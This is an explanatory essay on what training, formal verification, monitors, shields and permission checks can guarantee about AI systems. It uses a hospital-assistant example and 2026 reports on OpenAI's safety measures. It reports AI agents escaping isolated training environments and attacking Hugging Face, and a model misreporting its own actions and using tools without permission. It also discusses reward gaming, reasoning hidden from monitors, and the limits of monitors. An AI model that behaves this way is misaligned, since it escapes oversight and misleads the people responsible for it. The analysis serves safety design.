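We want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method passes ranges through the network. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1. This shows only that $y$ is at most 2. The bound is too loose because the method computes the ranges of $a$ and $b$ separately, even though they can't both be 1.

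A more precise method splits the problem into cases where the network is linear, which makes its maximum easy to find. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $b = 0$ and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $a = 0$ and $y$ is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the limit of 1.5.

Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units can give up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Good verifiers use range bounds to rule out most of them. But Großmann cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, so a method that was always fast could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

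ReLU units can compute logical operations. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then $\max(0, x+y-1)$ is "x and y", $1-\max(0, 1-x-y)$ is "x or y", and $1-x$ is "not x". A network can therefore compute any logical formula, with extra units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. Finding an input that makes the output 1 then means finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

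Language models are transformers, in which *attention* lets each position in a text draw on other positions. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose attention picks exactly one position at a time. The memory required can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Ordinary language models average over many positions, so the result does not directly apply to them. Großmann notes that these are all worst-case results and that a particular network may be much easier to verify.

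Katz and colleagues used their method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. They proved, for example, that a network never recommends certain turns when the other aircraft is in a given region. Later tools have proved properties of image classifiers with more than 100 million weights, but usually only that very small changes to an image do not change its label.

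Language models can have thousands of times as many weights, which makes them harder to verify. A verifier also needs a mathematical description of the inputs and the acceptable outputs, and nobody has one for dangerous requests or answers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues used the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of proposals that each have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that its chance of failing is below a stated limit. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had earlier argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

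A proof of this kind would cover rare events that no feasible number of tests would reveal, and situations that developers could test only by causing harm. Developers wouldn't need to understand how the system works, only to check the proof.

The main objection is that the proof covers only the specification and the world model it uses. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of failure within the model is at most one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The developer can then be sure only that the overall chance of failure is at most about 1%, and a tighter proof would barely lower that limit.

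Großmann gives an example of what a model might leave out. An AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins interact, which seems harmless given current knowledge. Later, a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, and the same work could help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. A proof based on the earlier knowledge would be logically valid but would not have covered this risk.

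A developer can make the world model more cautious by including many ways the world might work and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. But if the model includes too many possibilities, no useful action will be provably safe. The developer can also monitor the system and stop it when observations no longer fit the model, though this helps only if the mismatch appears before the harm.

The objection is more serious for properties that involve more of the world. The rule "never call the delete function" is again easier to prove than "never lose data", because the proof requires an accurate model of only the programming language and the computer. Proving that the system never loses data also requires an accurate model of the disks, the backups and everyone else who can change the files.

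## Which properties can be left to training, and which need other safeguards?

A developer can secure different properties of a system in different ways. An assistant can learn to write clear letters from examples, while a few lines of ordinary code stop it from deleting files. Five questions help a developer decide how much of each property to leave to training.

1. *Can someone judge the property from a finite record?* If a fixed number of steps settles whether the system has met the requirement, training can come with a PAC guarantee. If a finite record can show only violations, as with "never delete a file", a monitor may be able to block them. If it can show only success, the developer can add a deadline. If it can show neither, as with the system's goal, the developer has to substitute narrower requirements that people can judge.
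2. *Are there labelled examples of violations?* Without them, a learner may never find out that its rule allows too much.
3. *Will use resemble training?* A low error rate on familiar inputs may not last if the inputs change or users search for ones that fail.
4. *What failure rate is tolerable?* By the rule of three, showing that failures are rarer than one in $N$ takes about $3N$ clean tests. If that is more than the developer can run and judge, something besides training has to keep the rate down.
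5. *Can someone undo a mistake?* If so, people can correct failures as they find them. If not, a safeguard has to act before the system does.

Training alone is enough when all five answers are favourable, as they are for sorting a hospital's incoming post by department. Anyone can see where a letter went, the archive contains thousands of labelled letters and past sorting errors, next month's post will look much like last month's, and staff can forward the one letter in a hundred that goes to the wrong place.

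None of the six properties from the first section does as well.

| Property | Strongest guarantee from training | Assumption it rests on | Safeguard for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining dangerous requests | A chosen limit on the error rate for requests like those in training | Raters label correctly, and users don't search for requests that fail | A separate filter on answers, and monitoring of real use |
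| Admitting ignorance | A chosen limit on the rate of wrong answers to questions like those in training | The examples reflect what this particular model knows | Links to sources that a program or a person can check |
| Never revealing a secret | A low rate of leaks per conversation | Attackers don't adapt, and the judge recognises a paraphrased leak | Keeping the secret out of the system |
| Staying within granted permissions | A nearly optimal chance of compliance over a fixed number of steps | The environment is the same, and tasks are no longer than in training | A permission check outside the model |
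| Eventually answering | A nearly optimal chance of answering by a deadline | The environment is the same | A timer that passes the request to a person |
| Pursuing the intended goal | Accurate predictions of what raters would say about similar cases | Raters can recognise what they want | Narrow tasks, limited permissions and human approval |

Some methods estimate a range for the chance that a policy complies with permissions that must hold indefinitely. But Yang and colleagues point out that in the worst case this range is trivial, meaning it could run from 0 to 100%.

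The safeguard for dangerous requests, a separate filter, is the weakest in the table because it also has to learn from examples and may make the same mistakes as the model.

### An assistant for patient records

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads patient records, drafts 200 letters a day for doctors to sign, and books 300 appointments a day from referrals. The hospital works 250 days a year. The tolerable rates below are illustrative, and the test numbers come from the rule of three.

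| Requirement | Tolerable failure rate | Clean tests needed | Main safeguard besides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft makes no claim that the record doesn't support | 1 in 100 drafts | 300 | A doctor reads and signs each letter |
| The draft states when the record lacks a needed fact | 1 in 1,000 such cases | 3,000 | A program checks each fact against the record |
| The draft contains nothing from another patient's record | 1 in 500,000 drafts | 1.5 million | Access to one record at a time |
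| The assistant never changes or deletes a record | None | No number is enough | Read-only access |
| The appointment is at the right clinic, with the right urgency | 1 in 500 bookings | 1,500 | A clerk approves urgent bookings |
| Each referral gets an appointment within a day | 1 in 100 referrals | 300 | A timer passes late referrals to a clerk |

Training can be the main safeguard against unsupported claims, because doctors can correct a draft before it goes out. However, a test that allows no failures can reject a good assistant. An assistant that makes an unsupported claim in one draft in 200 has half the failure rate the hospital allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The hospital could instead test 1,700 drafts and accept up to ten failures. This gives the same 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100, and the good assistant passes about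 three times in four.

To test whether the assistant's drafts point out missing information, the hospital can delete a known fact from a real record and check the draft. This makes 3,000 labelled cases easy to produce. But real gaps may differ from these deletions. For instance, they may be most common in the records of patients who have just moved from another hospital.

The limit on leaks between patients allows one leak in ten years. Testing whether the assistant meets it would mean reading 1.5 million letters, which at one a minute would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. It is much easier to let the assistant open only the record of the patient it is writing about. The hospital must also avoid fine-tuning the model on patient records, since the model might memorise them. A letter could still reveal information about other people from the patient's own record, such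 as a sister's diagnosis. To prevent that, the hospital still depends on training and on the doctor who signs the letter.

Giving the assistant read-only access stops it from changing records, with no need for training. If the records system offers 40 operations, staff can try each one from the assistant's account and confirm that those that change data fail, so they don't need to sample the assistant's behaviour.

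Past referrals and the clerks' decisions on them provide labelled examples for training the assistant to book appointments. An error rate of one in 500 means about three wrong appointments a week, most of which the patient or clinic can rearrange. But if 2% of referrals are urgent and all the errors fell on these, one urgent referral in ten would go wrong, and nobody can undo a late cancer diagnosis. A clerk should therefore approve every booking that the referring doctor marked as urgent, which is about six a day. These bookings must be selected using the doctor's form, because an assistant that misjudges urgency would also send the clerk the wrong ones.

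The timer works even if the assistant crashes. If 1% of referrals miss the deadline, the clerk gets three extra a day.

An assistant could meet all six requirements and still pursue the wrong goal. If the hospital rewarded it for each completed booking, it might learn to leave complicated referrals to the timer. No sample size rules this out. Senior staff can review a random selection of its work each month, including the referrals it left to the clerk, and change the reward if they find a pattern.

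### What each safeguard guarantees

Withholding data gives a very strong guarantee. If a secret never reaches the system, directly or indirectly, the system behaves the same way whatever the secret is, so nothing it writes or leaves out can reveal the secret. This meets even the strict secrecy rule in the previous section. But the system also can't use the withheld data for good purposes. For example, the hospital's assistant couldn't compare two siblings' records and notice signs of an inherited disease.

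Withholding permissions works similarly. An assistant that can read records and send email to any address can leak a record. If it can only save drafts, somebody else has to send them.

A monitor can also enforce a rule while a system runs, by watching the system's steps and stopping it before a step that would break the rule. The computer scientist Fred Schneider studied such monitors in 2000. For example, a rule might forbid sending messages after opening a patient record. The monitor needs only two states, "no record opened" and "record opened", and it stops the system if it tries to send a message in the second state.

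Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only prohibitions. A monitor bases its decision on the steps so far, so if it stops a run at some step, it stops every run that begins the same way. It should therefore stop a run only when no continuation could satisfy the rule. A liveness requirement like "eventually answer" never reaches that point, because the answer could still come later. Monitors also can't enforce the stricter secrecy rule, because it compares what a program does with two different secrets, and a monitor observes only one run.

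Monitors can enforce some prohibitions that reinforcement learning cannot guarantee in an unknown environment. But a monitor must recognise a violation before it happens and be able to prevent it. Pérez-Acle cites a later result by Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Schneider that limits monitors to rules whose violations can be confirmed. Pérez-Acle also cites a recent result by Ray on gates placed before an AI agent's tool calls, which can enforce a prohibition if they can recognise which histories still comply. "Never call the delete function" easily meets that condition, but "never send a misleading letter" doesn't.

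A monitor that blocks an action only when it would immediately break a rule may step in too late. Suppose a clinic has ten appointments left today and has promised to see up to three urgent patients who may still arrive. A monitor that blocks only double bookings would let the assistant fill all ten with routine patients, leaving none for urgent ones. A *shield* uses a model of the environment to work out which situations still allow the rule to hold whatever happens next, and blocks any action that leads out of them. Here, the number of free appointments must never fall below the number of urgent patients who may still come, so the shield allows seven routine bookings and blocks the eighth.

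Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace any unsafe action it chooses. Either way, the agent can follow the rule throughout training instead of learning it from violations. The guarantee depends on a model of the environment, the kind of knowledge that Yang and colleagues' learner lacks. For example, the clinic breaks its promise if four urgent patients arrive. An agent trained with a shield may also never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so the developer should keep the shield in place after training.

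An absolute shield can be too restrictive when almost every action carries some risk. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a probabilistic version, which blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one. This allows more useful actions but gives up the absolute guarantee. It also needs reasonable estimates of the probabilities.

For some outputs, the system can supply evidence that a simple program can check. A letter might link each dose to an entry in the patient's record, and the program would reject the letter if the numbers differ. This catches an invented dose, but if a doctor typed 50 mg instead of 5 mg into the record, a letter that repeats the error passes. The program also doesn't detect whether the letter omits something important. A complete mathematical proof gives a stronger guarantee, but the hospital would first need a precise definition of a correct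 letter. With either kind of evidence, the checker also rejects good outputs that lack the evidence it needs.

Human approval covers rules that nobody can write down precisely, and an agent can also ask for help before an irreversible action. How reliable approval is depends on the person's attention. If 1% of the hospital's 200 daily drafts contain an error and the doctors catch 90% of these, about one wrong letter a week reaches a patient. If the assistant improves until only one draft in 1,000 is wrong, doctors may check less carefully. If they then catch only half the errors, one wrong letter goes out every two weeks, so a tenfold drop in the assistant's errors only halves the number that reach patients.

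Approving each action separately can also miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. Sometimes the model took steps that looked acceptable individually but together led to outcomes nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user reviews it.

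Each of these safeguards can fail if it is misconfigured. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, attributed this to a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Theorems about monitors and shields assume that the monitored channel is the only one. Developers have to test that assumption, and retest it whenever the system around the model changes.

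### How developers now divide the work

A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case for the hospital's assistant would include the table of requirements, the test results, and evidence that the access limits work.

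OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

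The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that assign separate jobs to training, containment and monitoring. In training, developers should clean the data and avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in a task. Containment requires repeated attempts to break out of the isolated training environments so that developers can find and close gaps. Monitoring should include an alert that reaches a person on call and automatically pauses the run. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because rewarding that reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that hides misbehaviour from monitors. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't address how people use the finished model.

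OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the division between training and other safeguards to deployment. During training, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As a model gets wider access, OpenAI depends more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. This order makes sense because an isolated model can't do much work, and there is more evidence about a model's behaviour by the time it reaches users. But the strictest limits loosen just as mistakes begin to affect more people, so the evidence that training worked has to be good.

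In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it decided the evidence for the model was not good enough. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services when that might be unsafe.

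Permission checks only partly solve the second problem. A check can block a tool that the user never granted, but a user who grants access to email for one task may not want the model to write to a client about another. No list of permissions covers every such case, so the model has to judge when to ask. OpenAI could have restricted the model's tools further, but that would have made the model less useful, and a permission check would not have made its reports honest.

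Monitoring can limit the harm from such misjudgements if it works quickly enough. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began monitoring more of its models' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

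OpenAI tested the new monitoring on a simulation of the July attack. The monitoring could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the system. The September escape is a better test, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

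In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how the software checks whether a job is still authorised each time it needs output from a model. Jobs in which models act as agents must have an approved safety case. If Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output, so work stops rather than continuing without the safeguard. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, and an agent may take many actions in that time, so irreversible actions still need a block or advance approval.

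Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. In November, it gave four outside organisations access to its models and safeguards, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California sued OpenAI the same month, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anthropic also slowed down, delaying pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

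### More training or less?

The best argument for relying more on training is that outside safeguards cover only the failures their designers anticipated, and a long task gives a model many chances to find a gap. OpenAI found that its long-running model got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training it to remember them kept its behaviour aligned for longer. A permission check can't stop a model from forgetting its instructions, and a model that remembers them will also follow the ones the check doesn't cover.

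The evidence for that improvement is limited, however. OpenAI gives no figures, and it introduced better monitoring at the same time. When it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the monitoring missed to be minor. After OpenAI restored limited access, it saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards for several weeks, but the training and the monitoring may both have contributed.

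Outside safeguards also require extra computing, interrupt users with false alarms and restrict what a system can do. If training makes violations rarer, people have fewer alerts to investigate and can examine each one more carefully. Training also works where no monitor is present, such as when someone runs a copy of the model on their own computer.

GPT-6.1 Astra's results are a reason to rely less on training. The model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authorised scope, even though OpenAI was trying to improve both. Good behaviour in one version therefore doesn't guarantee it in the next, and developers have to measure it again each time. By contrast, a read-only account stays read-only when the developer replaces the model. However, OpenAI hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it in future releases, so it evidently expects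 better training to help.

Attempts to break a rule can also reveal problems with training, even when an outside safeguard blocks them. Thezvi argues that developers should treat blocked attempts as incidents. At the hospital, a blocked attempt to delete a record does no harm, but it shows that the assistant did not learn the rule in training. If staff count only successful deletions, they may conclude that the assistant is reliable and give it wider access.

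Monitoring may become less dependable as models improve. In about December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model, because monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Withholding data doesn't depend on understanding the model, so the hospital has a reason to keep other patients' records out of the assistant's reach even after years without a leak.
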